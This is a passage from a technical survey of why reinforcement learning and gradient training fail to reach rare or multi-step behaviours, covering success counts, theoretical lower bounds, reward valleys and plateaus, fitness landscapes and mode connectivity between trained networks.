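Large groups waste attempts when a group contains several successes, which happens only on problems with a fairly high success rate. This explains why large groups did badly in the puzzles, where the hammer can win only in the 5% of rooms that are changed. With groups of 256, the standard budget of 102,400 attempts covers 400 problems, about 20 of them in changed rooms. Only one of ten runs learned the switch.

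Showing those 400 problems eight times each, using eight times as much compute, raised the success rate to ten of ten. Extra gradient steps do not explain the gain, because spreading 1,600 problems over four times as many steps left the success rate at six of ten.

Repetition also helped when the number of groups stayed the same. With groups of 4, six of ten runs learned the switch when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about six in every case. It uses success rates from before training, but training raises them. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch was six times its starting value on problems that had appeared eight times, and about 2.5 times on problems that had not appeared in the run. The count is therefore a lower bound for repeated problems.

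The count also fits the results of longer training on the 1-in-232 switch, where it predicted 15.1 successes in 20 runs and 15 runs succeeded. It predicts that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget for a 50% chance of success.

Restarting is a poor use of that budget. When the researchers spent a fixed budget on a single run from the starting model, the switch appeared for nine of ten seeds. When they divided it into two, four or eight runs, the switch appeared in at least one run for seven, five and three seeds respectively. Each restart discards any progress the previous run had made towards its first successes. Continuing a failed run taught the switch in 21 of 30 cases, compared with nine of ten long runs from the starting model, though this difference could be due to chance.

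Because the model uses the same weights in every situation, rewards in one situation can change its behaviour in another. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one particular obstacle of the nine, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general skill, switching tools after repeated failure, from its successes on the other obstacles. Sharing weights can also weaken a useful behaviour: in the runs where the model switched too rarely for training to establish the behaviour, training cut the probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The two-answer calculation cannot produce such a fall, because in it the better answer always becomes more likely. The probability likely fell because rewards for using the key elsewhere also made the model more likely to use it where the hammer was needed.

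**Other training recipes.** Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made twelve changes to the recipe, including different learning rates and model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million weights. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed.

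Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation raised the requirement by about half. This is surprising because the division gives a lone success more weight. But it also gives more weight to groups with a lone failure, which may be common when the key usually works, and this could explain the result.

Nothing yet supports applying the figure of 35 to a large language model. It comes from small models, one artificial task and variants of one algorithm, and even in that setting the fit failed to predict results for recipes outside the range it was based on. The researchers tried the puzzles on Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, but they could not run the test because the final model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it made invalid moves. For a large model, the count is more useful for comparing group sizes, problem sets and budgets than for predicting whether a particular run will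 succeed.

The estimated number of successful groups also depends on how accurately the starting rate was measured. Zero successes in 200 attempts are compatible with any rate up to 1.5%, so 10,000 groups of 8 could include anywhere from zero to about 1,100 successful groups.

### Lower bounds from the starting model

Two sets of theorems limit how much a better algorithm can reduce the number of successes needed. Both apply to simplified models in which only the last layer learns.

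Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define coverage as the largest ratio, across all answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the starting model gives it 1 time in 1,000, the ratio is at least 500. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to this ratio, up to a cap that depends on the number of features and on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, unless it scores a sizeable share of all possible answers.

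The proof hides one good answer among many. An algorithm can sample from the starting model until it finds that answer, or search blindly through possible weights for a policy that favours it, and both take a lot of computation. The theorem assumes that the algorithm gets an answer's features only by sampling that answer. Its bound applies to the number of answers sampled, not the number scored, and Foster and colleagues note that methods which explore deliberately can need far fewer scores.

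Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count the scored answers instead. They assume that every prompt has exactly one right answer, of fixed length, and that some setting of the weights puts each right token ahead of every wrong one by a margin γ. On prompts where the starting model gives the right answer with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient brings the error down to ε with about

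(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α term matches the 1/(2p) wait in the two-answer case.

The prompts with the lowest success rates matter most for reducing the error over a whole set of prompts. If the trained model is to fail on no more than 10% of prompts, the relevant α is the success rate that the starting model exceeds on the other 90%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm in their setting can do much better in the worst case. Where the starting model is no better than random guessing, the amount of training needed can grow as k^N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the size of the vocabulary. A reward that checks every token as the model writes it reduces this factor to about N × k.

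Their measurements on 500 maths problems are consistent with this. Qwen3-8B, a trained model, answered correctly more often than its pretrained version across most of the difficulty range, but on the hardest problems the estimated success rate was zero for both. These estimates come from samples, so zero could simply mean that successes were too rare to appear.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the limit as absolute because, in its equations, an answer that starts with probability zero stays there. But a softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so for a language model the obstacle is usually the amount of training needed. Real models also differ from those in both sets of theorems because most problems have many acceptable answers and the models' features change during training. The lower bounds therefore show that some problems need this much training with any method,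 but not that any particular maths or coding problem is one of them.

### When the right answers are not enough

Demonstration training pushes strongly toward each answer it is given, but it can still fail to teach the network the rule behind the answers. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, link this failure to how well the network matches the rule before training. For each neuron, they measure the correlation between its output and the target over all inputs, square it, and average the result over random initial weights. The initial alignment is the highest of these averages across neurons.

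They prove that if this alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the number of inputs n grows, gradient descent cannot do noticeably better than guessing in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. The result assumes the following:

- The target maps strings of ±1 to ±1, and all strings are equally likely.
- The network is fully connected, its size grows only as a power of n, and its initial weights are independent draws from one distribution.
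- Every gradient has some random noise, which stands for limited precision.
- The network has to learn an extended version of the target, with extra inputs that do not affect the answer.

The last condition excludes parity over all the inputs, because the proof relies on reordering the inputs to turn one target into many different ones, and reordering does not change this parity. Abbe and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that the failure extends to this case.

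Whether gradient descent can learn parity can depend on how the initial weights are chosen. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied parity over all d inputs in a two-layer network. If the first-layer weights are randomly set to +1 or −1, gradient descent learns parity perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in d. If they are drawn from a normal distribution, it does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. The negative result holds for noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss, using exact averages over all inputs.

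The arithmetic inside a single neuron explains the difference. Each input is +1 or −1, and so is its product with a weight of +1 or −1. The sum of these products shows how many of them are −1, and whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the inputs, up to a sign fixed by the weights. Every neuron's sum therefore determines the parity before training begins, and the output layer only has to extract it. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, the sums for odd and even counts overlap. Abbe and colleagues show that very small random changes to the ±1 weights, of size around 1/d, do no harm.

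The paper also gives a measure that applies to other targets: the expected squared difference between the initial gradient on the real labels and the gradient on coin-flip labels. If that difference is exponentially small, the first steps carry almost no information about the target, and under the paper's conditions on the network and the noise, later steps do not recover it.

A few demonstrations with intermediate steps can make parity learnable when reinforcement learning follows next-token training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies training data in which most examples give only the parity and a few also show the working. When the worked examples are rare, next-token training alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation. Reinforcement learning afterwards strengthens the long answers that include the working, because they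 are correct more often. For linear models that write one token at a time, the paper proves that the combined training is efficient as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small in the number of inputs.

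## Looking for valleys and plateaus in the reward

A behaviour can be common enough for training to sample and still lose ground, because it pays only when two changes come together. The smallest example has two decisions. A safe first action pays 0.3 and ends the attempt. With probability x the policy takes a risky first action instead, and it then makes the correct second choice with probability y. A risky attempt pays 1 if the second choice is correct and nothing if it is wrong, so the average reward is

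J = xy + 0.3(1 − x)

The best policy has x = 1 and y = 1 and earns 1. The slopes in the two directions are

∂J/∂x = y − 0.3

∂J/∂y = x

The risky action is worth taking only if the policy follows it up correctly more than 30% of the time. When that probability, y, is 0.1, the risky action earns 0.1 on average and the safe action earns 0.3, so training makes the risky action rarer. The slope of the reward with respect to y is always positive, but it equals x, the probability of taking the risky action. The training signal for following up correctly therefore weakens as the policy takes the risky action less often.

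### Two routes to the best policy

Suppose the policy starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1. On the straight line from there to (1, 1), a fraction t of the way along, x = t and y = 0.1 + 0.9t. The reward is

J = 0.3 − 0.2t + 0.9t²

The reward falls from 0.3 to about 0.289 at t = 0.11, is back at 0.3 by t = 0.22, and then climbs to 1. The valley is only 0.011 deep, but gradient training responds to the slope at the current policy, and the reward slopes down at the start of this line.

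Another route avoids the valley. Raising y from 0.1 to 1 while x stays at 0 leaves the reward at 0.3, because a policy that never takes the risky action never faces the second choice. Raising x afterwards steadily increases the reward, since J = 0.3 + 0.7x. But the reward is constant on the first leg, so the gradient along it is zero and does not move the policy forward.

### What a run does from a given start

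If training adjusts x and y directly, as numbers kept between 0 and 1, the border between the basins is the line x + y = 0.3. Exact gradient training keeps x² − (0.3 − y)² constant, so every start below the line ends at x = 0 and every start above it ends at the best policy. From (0.1, 0.1), x reaches zero when y has risen only to 0.127, and training stops there. From (0.25, 0.1), x falls to 0.15 by the time y reaches 0.3, and then both rise.

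A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and here that turns the trap into a delay. This is the course of an exact-gradient run from (0.1, 0.1), with time measured as before in steps multiplied by step size:

| Time | x | y | Average reward | Attempts that earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| 58 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0% |
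| 148 | 0.046 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.3% |
| 183 | 0.280 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 22% |

The risky action becomes more common than the safe one at about 187 units. If x starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, this takes about 2,000 units. A single answer that starts at 1%, with no safe alternative to compete with, takes only 54 units.

For most of the run, the average reward stays near 0.3 and the risky action seems to be disappearing, while the second skill steadily improves. A run that samples its attempts may not get through this stretch, because only about one attempt in a hundred earns the full reward and a few unlucky batches can lower x further.

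### A grid with two goals

The same thing happens in a slightly larger world. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained a softmax policy on a 5×5 grid in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. The agent always began in the top left corner. One neighbouring corner held the larger reward and the other a smaller one, so "always go down" and "always go right" were both locally optimal. About 25% of random starting weights led to the smaller reward. Unlucky sampling can't explain these failures, because the researchers calculated the gradient exactly.

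At the worse solution, Ahmed and colleagues found that the gradient was negligible and the reward curved very slightly downward in every direction they tried. The straight line between the two solutions had two flat regions with a sharp valley between them. They warn that two solutions that look isolated on such a line may be joined by another path. Their measurements also cannot distinguish a permanent trap from a delay like the one in the table, though the difference hardly matters for a run with a finite budget.

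The failures disappeared with an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the choice of actions random and was gradually reduced during training. With the bonus in place, many directions led upward from the worse solution.

### Long chains and where attempts begin

Adding more steps makes the first one harder to learn. If the risky action needs several correct choices after it, the slope for x is the product of their probabilities minus 0.3. If the policy gets each later choice right half the time, the slope is +0.2 with one later choice and −0.05 with two. Even at 90% accuracy per choice, twelve later choices are enough to make the safe action look better.

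Bhandari and Russo consider a chain of states in which the agent can move left or right from each state and always starts in the same place. Earlier work had used such chains to show that a poor policy can have a tiny gradient. Bhandari and Russo argue that without a spread of starting states, the chain can have a worse problem, a true local optimum that is not the best policy. A state that the policy never visits contributes nothing to the average reward, so no small change in behaviour there can improve that reward.

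They also give conditions that rule such traps out:

- The set of available policies is closed under improvement. Take any policy in the set and find the best change to its next action in each state, assuming it behaves as before afterwards. The improved policy must also be in the set.
- The problem of choosing that next action has no bad flat points of its own.
- Attempts begin, at least sometimes, in every state that the best policy visits.

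The earlier two-state example, where one number sets the policy in both states, does not meet the first condition. When the policy nearly always goes left, the best change is to stay left in the left state and right in the right state, but one number cannot produce both choices.

If all three conditions hold, every point with zero gradient is a best policy. Under a slightly stronger version of the second condition the cost is also "gradient dominated", which means that the size of the gradient limits how far the policy can be from the best. In the simplest form of this property,

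cost − lowest possible cost ≤ constant × (length of the gradient)²

A policy with a small gradient must then be nearly optimal, but how small the gradient must be depends on the constant. The constant grows when mistakes in other states are hard to detect from the starting states, and the guarantee can become too weak to be useful.

The two-step example satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, because every attempt begins at the first decision. If a fraction s of attempts began at the second decision, the slope for y would be (1 − s)x + s, which is positive even at x = 0. Training would raise y past 0.3, after which x would rise too. The grid used by Ahmed and colleagues also had a single starting state.

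### A path without loss nearly always exists

*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves a theorem that seems at first to contradict these failures. For any chosen level of reward, the policies that earn at least that much form a connected set, meaning that any two of them are joined by a continuous path along which the reward never drops below that level. A policy at a worse solution can therefore always change into the best one without passing through a valley.

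The proof constructs the path. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be how often two policies visit state s. For each α between 0 and 1, the policy on the path chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = [αμ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)π₂(a|s)] / [αμ₁(s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)]

In each state, the formula gives more weight to the policy that visits that state more often. The frequencies of states and actions along the path are then a weighted average of those at the two ends. Average reward is the sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it changes linearly from one end to the other.

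In the two-step example, the formula gives the route that raises y first. The route runs from x = 0.01 and y = 0.1 to (1, 1). One per cent of the way along, x is only 0.02 but y is already 0.55. At five per cent, x is 0.06 and y is 0.86. The starting policy hardly ever reaches the second decision, so its bad choices there get almost no weight. The ordinary straight line gives them far more weight, which is why the reward dips along it.

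Zeng and colleagues assume that an agent following any policy eventually visits every state, and does so irregularly enough that the frequency of visits to each state stabilises. The two-step example breaks this assumption at x = 0, where the formula would make y jump from 0.1 to 1. The route that raises y first still exists, but it has to be constructed by hand.

The version for neural networks also requires the first layer to be at least twice as wide as the number of states, and each later layer to be narrower than the one before. For a language model, a state is all the text so far, so there are too many possible states for any real network to be nearly wide enough.

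The theorem and the failed runs are compatible because a path along which reward never falls can still have long flat stretches, where training does not move. The theorem's construction also chooses its direction using the better policy, which a training run does not have yet.

Zeng and colleagues use two small functions to show that neither connected sets nor gradient domination implies the other. One function has two equal peaks and no other flat points, so climbing always reaches a maximum, but the maxima are not connected. The other is shaped like a volcano. Its maxima form a connected ring around the rim, but the gradient is also zero at the bottom of the crater. Connectedness therefore does not guarantee the usable gradients that training needs along the way to a behaviour.

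### Early commitment in a simulated career

Two studies from 2026 follow the process in richer simulations. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career. Working harder earns more that year but damages the knees, which reduces what the worker can earn later. They calculated a near-optimal plan by working backwards from retirement, and it was steady, low effort from the beginning. They then fixed how the worker divides time between tasks and let a policy-gradient method learn only how hard to work.

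Eight of ten seeds learned to work at full effort from the first year and slow down as the damage built up. Their final score for knee survival was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for the calculated plan. All eight reached maximum initial effort within about the first 1% of training. Training on careers of 13, 20 or 30 years produced almost the same policy as training on 49-year careers, which suggests that immediate rewards determined the policy before long-term consequences could affect it.

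A simplified version of the problem gives the direction of the first update. With two effort levels that start out equally likely,

expected push towards high effort = ¼ × (value of high effort − value of low effort)

Both values are calculated as if the policy will behave afterwards as it does now, so a policy that cannot yet make use of a healthy knee gets little benefit from protecting it. The term y − 0.3 in the two-step example is also a difference between two such values.

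Maass and Janzen tested this account by changing the network's initial bias so that effort started at about 0.2, close to the calculated plan. Four of ten seeds then escaped the full-effort solution, compared with two of ten before. They had decided beforehand that six or more escapes would confirm their account and three or fewer would refute it, so four counted as "nuanced". With ten seeds per condition, a difference of two could easily be chance. Only two of the four runs that escaped ended near the best outcome; one dropped to almost no effort late in the career and another kept oscillating. The other six runs went back to full effort within the first 10,000 updates, despite starting near a good value.

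In a second simulation, of a basketball career, four of ten seeds ended in the full-effort pattern and three came close to the calculated plan. The two simulations share their underlying code, so the second only partly replicates the first.

### Falling off a cliff in the reward

A plateau can also catch a policy that has already learned something useful. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The opponent always bid 5. In a single auction for an item worth v, a bid a earns

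- 0 if a is below 5
- v − a if a is above 5

The best bid is just above 5, so training that improves the policy also moves it closer to bids that lose. Suppose the bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a mean of 6, about 98% of bids win. If one oversized update moves the mean to 3.5, only about 1 in 740 wins. The experiment used 250 bids per update, so 71% of batches would then contain no win. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an episode with zero reward contributes nothing to the update, so a batch without a win leaves the policy unchanged.

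Their runs began with an average bid of 10, safely on the winning side. One method used a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. At one learning rate, all three of its seeds improved substantially, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there. The simplest method, which had no critic, collapsed early in all three seeds at its lowest learning rate.

Limiting the length of each update prevented the collapse in all 18 runs of the method without a critic, half of which subtracted a learned baseline. Some runs with a critic still collapsed. Close to one of these collapses, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy would actually get. A bid just above 5 was worth about 15 and a bid below 5 about 10, but the critic's estimates were about −5 and 0. Because the critic ranked the bids in the wrong order, smaller steps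 would still have led towards the plateau. They tested only three seeds per setting and one kind of auction.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) reports a similar fall that a critic's reversed ranking does not explain. The experiment rewarded actions only in a narrow interval. PPO found the interval and concentrated on it, then drifted away after about ten rounds. As a bell-curve policy narrows, a single action far from its centre can cause a very large update. Once the policy has left the interval, it seldom samples a reward that would bring it back.

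### Fitness valleys in evolution

Evolutionary biologists have long questioned the same picture of peaks and valleys. In a fitness landscape, position represents the genetic sequence and height represents reproductive success. When the landscape is drawn in two dimensions, a population on a low peak has to cross a valley to reach a higher peak. Real sequences can change in many more directions, and some of those directions may lead around the valley.

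Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, tested this with models that predict the structure each RNA or protein sequence forms. They gave every structure a random fitness, then looked for a route of single mutations from one randomly chosen structure to another along which fitness never fell. For RNA sequences of 12 letters, a route existed about 97% of the time. Routes existed more than 60% of the time in six of the eight models, but at most 1.3% of the time in the other two, both of which model protein folding.

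Most routes disappeared when Greenbury and colleagues allowed only some positions in a sequence to mutate, so the number of directions mattered. Having many sequences that form the same structure also helped, because a population can drift among these equally fit sequences until a better structure is one mutation away. Randomly reassigning structures to sequences broke up the groups of sequences with the same structure and cut the RNA figure to about 38%.

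Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, explain when peaks should be rare. Take a connected group of sequences with the same structure, and let ε be the number of different structures one mutation away from it. If fitness is random, each of the ε + 1 structures is equally likely to be the fittest, so

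chance that the group is a peak = 1/(ε + 1)

With 99 neighbouring structures, the chance is 1%. If groups have few different neighbours on average, there are unlikely to be routes to the highest peak.

The point about dimensions applies at least loosely to neural networks, since one extra number was enough to remove the trap in Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem. The rest of the argument applies less well. A population crosses a plateau because random mutations keep moving it, but the gradient on a plateau is zero. Noise from other problems in a batch may move a network's weights, but a GRPO group with equal rewards contributes no gradient. The assumption that fitness is random is also generous. In the two-step example, the halfway strategy does badly because the risky action has no value until the policy has the second skill.

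*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016) notes that populations can also sometimes cross a real valley through genetic drift or recombination, which mixes genes from different individuals. Ordinary gradient training of a single model has no counterpart to recombination.

Even in evolution, a population may not take a route that exists. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations of populations under ten sets of rules for how RNA letters pair. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest peak under three of the sets, and fewer did under the other seven.

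### Testing for a valley before a long run

The most informative test is to make the model try the halfway strategy and measure what it earns. Suppose a coding model can either patch a faulty module, which passes the tests 30% of the time, or rewrite it, which it rarely does. Prompting it to rewrite in 200 attempts measures y directly. If 10% pass, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the result is clearly below 30% and training will at first make rewriting rarer. More generally, the first step gains ground only if the success rate after it exceeds

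(safe reward − reward for failing) / (reward for succeeding − reward for failing)

The prompted rewrites may differ from those the model would choose to make, perhaps because it would choose only the easier modules. Measuring the reward for several mixtures of the two strategies shows whether it dips between them, but another path may avoid the dip. The same limitation applies to interpolating between the weights of two networks.

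Recording the parts of a behaviour separately can reveal progress that is hard to see in the total reward. In the table above, y triples while the average reward rises only from 0.28 to 0.30. Researchers can log how often the model takes the first step, how often it then finishes, and how much reward it gets when it does.

In the full version of Maass and Janzen's simulation, a single total score would have mixed up two failures that needed different remedies. The policy also chose how to divide its time, and a career ended early if the worker did too little bricklaying. The average career ended at age 27.8. When training continued past that point, with a penalty for too little bricklaying, the average fell to 24.7. Fixing the division of time took every career to 65, but the problem of excessive effort remained.

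Training from several starting points shows whether the outcome depends on which basin the policy starts in. In another test by Hsu and colleagues, the reward had a low peak at +1 and a higher one at −2. PPO settled on the lower peak when the policy began as a bell curve centred on 0, which was nearer to that peak. It found the higher one with a different type of policy that began almost evenly spread over the allowed actions. A few runs may not reveal this kind of dependence. If a quarter of starts fail, as in the grid of Ahmed and colleagues, there is a 24% chance that five runs will all succeed.

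One of the starting points should already show the desired behaviour, for instance after brief training on demonstrations. If the behaviour persists and earns more reward than the behaviour ordinary runs produce, the reward supports it and ordinary runs have trouble reaching it. If training removes it, either the reward favours something else or the updates are too large or noisy to keep it, as in the auctions. Repeating the run with smaller updates helps to distinguish these two causes.

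Training can stall even when the reward has no valley. Hsu and colleagues trained PPO on a single choice among 100 actions, of which about half gave no reward, about half gave roughly 0.5, and one gave 1. PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. Training with exact gradients would eventually find the best action here, so the failures came from sampling that action too rarely. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold reduced the failures to 15% of runs.

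For small models, Ahmed and colleagues offer a direct check of the surroundings. Take a random direction d in the weights, move a small distance a both ways along it, and compare the two changes in reward:

change forwards − change backwards = 2a × (slope along d)

change forwards + change backwards = a² × (curvature along d)

If stepping either way along every direction tried barely changes the reward, the policy is probably on a plateau. If every such step clearly lowers the reward, the policy is probably at a local optimum. The researchers who used this test applied it to models with hundreds of weights, and they warn that random directions are likely to miss the useful ones in larger models. For a language model, measuring the halfway strategy is more practical because it tests a direction already known to matter.

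## Checking for barriers between trained networks

Prompting a model to try a halfway strategy tests for a valley between behaviours. When two trained models are available, researchers can also look for a barrier between their weights. They mix the weights in some proportion λ and evaluate the result:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from A to B. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the barrier as the largest gap between the mixture's loss L and a blend of the two endpoint losses:

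barrier = largest value over λ of [L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)]

Suppose A has a loss of 2.0 and B a loss of 2.4:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the mixture | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.45 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Blend of endpoint losses | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.3, and testing only the midpoint would have underestimated it. Some papers instead subtract the average of the endpoint losses, which would give 0.4 here. The two definitions give the same result when the endpoints have equal loss.

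### Relabelled neurons and curved paths

Straight lines between independently trained networks usually cross high barriers, but some of that height comes from how the neurons happen to be ordered. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing any output.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Let the first neuron have incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second have incoming and outgoing weights of −1. The network then computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that also computes x. A mixture whose weights are a fraction λ of the way from the first network to the second outputs (1 − 2λ)²x.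 Halfway, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. If the test inputs are 1 and −1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

In 2018, two groups found curved paths that avoid such barriers. One of their methods, as described in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025), places a few points on the straight line between two trained networks, links them as if by springs, and moves each one at right angles to the path to lower its loss. Where the loss between two points is still high, it adds another. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) argues that these early methods do not reliably connect truly independent runs.

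Later work kept the straight line between networks but first reordered the neurons of one to match the other's. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that the first near-zero barriers after reordering were found in networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own image classifiers of normal or double width, barriers remained large even after reordering. Part of the remaining barrier may be another side effect of mixing. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), earlier researchers found that the activations of mixed networks can vary too little even after the neurons are matched, and that rescaling the activations helps.

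Some changes to a transformer's weights besides reordering neurons also leave its outputs the same. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, and rotating that list's coordinates does not affect the outputs if every layer's weights are adjusted to match. Theus and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation and neuron order that gave mixtures of the two networks the lowest loss. For two small GPT-2 models, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with reordering only, and 0.41 with rotations as well. For small image transformers, the corresponding barriers were 1.69, 0.45 and zero.

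### Billion-parameter models

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this approach to published language models by letting the alignment adjust both models. It measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss barrier of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after | Perplexity of the endpoints | Worst perplexity before | Worst perplexity after |
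|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | about 18 | 1,760 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | about 13 | 558 | 16 |
| Two 1.8B models trained on different datasets | 7.50 | 0.55 | about 15 | 27,900 | 27 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | about 11 | 36,400 | 52 |

Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B are about the same size, so size does not explain the differences. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training also matter.

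The low barriers overstate how well the mixtures work. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, but a mixture with its aligned partner scored 64.4%. On another set, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. The alignment had been trained on Wikipedia text, and some mixtures weighted heavily towards one model had lower perplexity on such text than either original model. The alignment cannot change what the two models compute, but it can fit the mixtures to the text, which probably accounts for part of the improvement in perplexity.

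### Different optimizers

An optimizer turns gradients into changes in the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer one, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update about equally strong in every direction. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, using GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights and five text datasets. After alignment, straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one adjustable bend in the middle of the line reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

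A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss started at 3.51, never exceeded 3.55 at the measured points, and ended at 3.48. Along the path, a measure of how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions rose from 61 to 140. The models on the path therefore had nearly the same loss but differed considerably inside.

The choice of optimizer can matter more in very small networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a network with two hidden neurons, there are data that both optimizers' solutions fit perfectly, but every path from one optimizer's solutions to the other's passes through a loss of at least ½. For two-layer networks with enough neurons, they prove that each optimizer's own solutions form a connected set.

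These theorems rely on weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and so limits where a run can settle. If AdamW converges, no weight can exceed a fixed size. Muon instead limits how much a whole weight matrix can stretch its input. Changing the optimizer can therefore change which solutions a run can reach, even with the same data and loss. The theorems do not predict which of the allowed solutions a particular run will find.

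### Models fine-tuned from the same start

Models that share a pretrained starting point often stay close enough that their weights can be mixed without alignment. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned separate Qwen 3.5 models, in three sizes, on maths, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They found the training length that gave each model its lowest validation loss, then continued training to five times that length. The average barrier between pairs of models grew steadily but stayed below 0.35.

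Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the modest barriers to their use of low-rank adapters, which restrict fine-tuning to a small set of directions in the weights. They did not test this explanation by also training all the weights. Despite the modest barriers, simply averaging all five models worked much worse after long training. After training for five times the best length, the averaged model had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy.

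Fine-tuning from a shared start can also lead to separate regions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random weights of the final layer. Some learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words, which gives the wrong answer when "The dog scared the cat" is followed by "The dog was scared by the cat".

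Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on a diagnostic set built to expose the shortcut with the five that did worst. Straight lines between models in the same group tended to cross no barrier, but lines between models in different groups crossed large barriers, even in the loss on ordinary test sentences. An algorithm for matching neurons found no reordering that would reduce these barriers, though the researchers could not rule one out. They found similar groups for a paraphrase task.

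More training did not reliably remove the shortcut. On the paraphrase task, some shortcut models near the edge of their group drifted towards the better group, but those near the centre became more firmly established in their own. More training alone would probably not have changed the behaviour of these central models.

A low barrier does not guarantee the same behaviour on new inputs, either. On lines between two shortcut models, the loss on ordinary sentences stayed low, while the loss on the diagnostic set fell substantially towards the middle. The same region therefore contained models with lower diagnostic loss than those training had found, although their accuracy did not always improve with the loss. Evaluating each mixture on a diagnostic set as well as the usual test set can reveal such differences.

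### Why training may not follow a path that exists

The alignments and bends described above all come from procedures that have access to both trained models. Like the connected sets of good policies in reinforcement learning, they show that a path exists but not that training would follow it.

A high barrier between two trained networks is weak evidence about which solutions training can reach, because each run has already reached its solution from its own starting point. The barrier suggests that further training is unlikely to turn one network into the other along the line where the barrier was measured, but not that either solution is hard to reach from the beginning.

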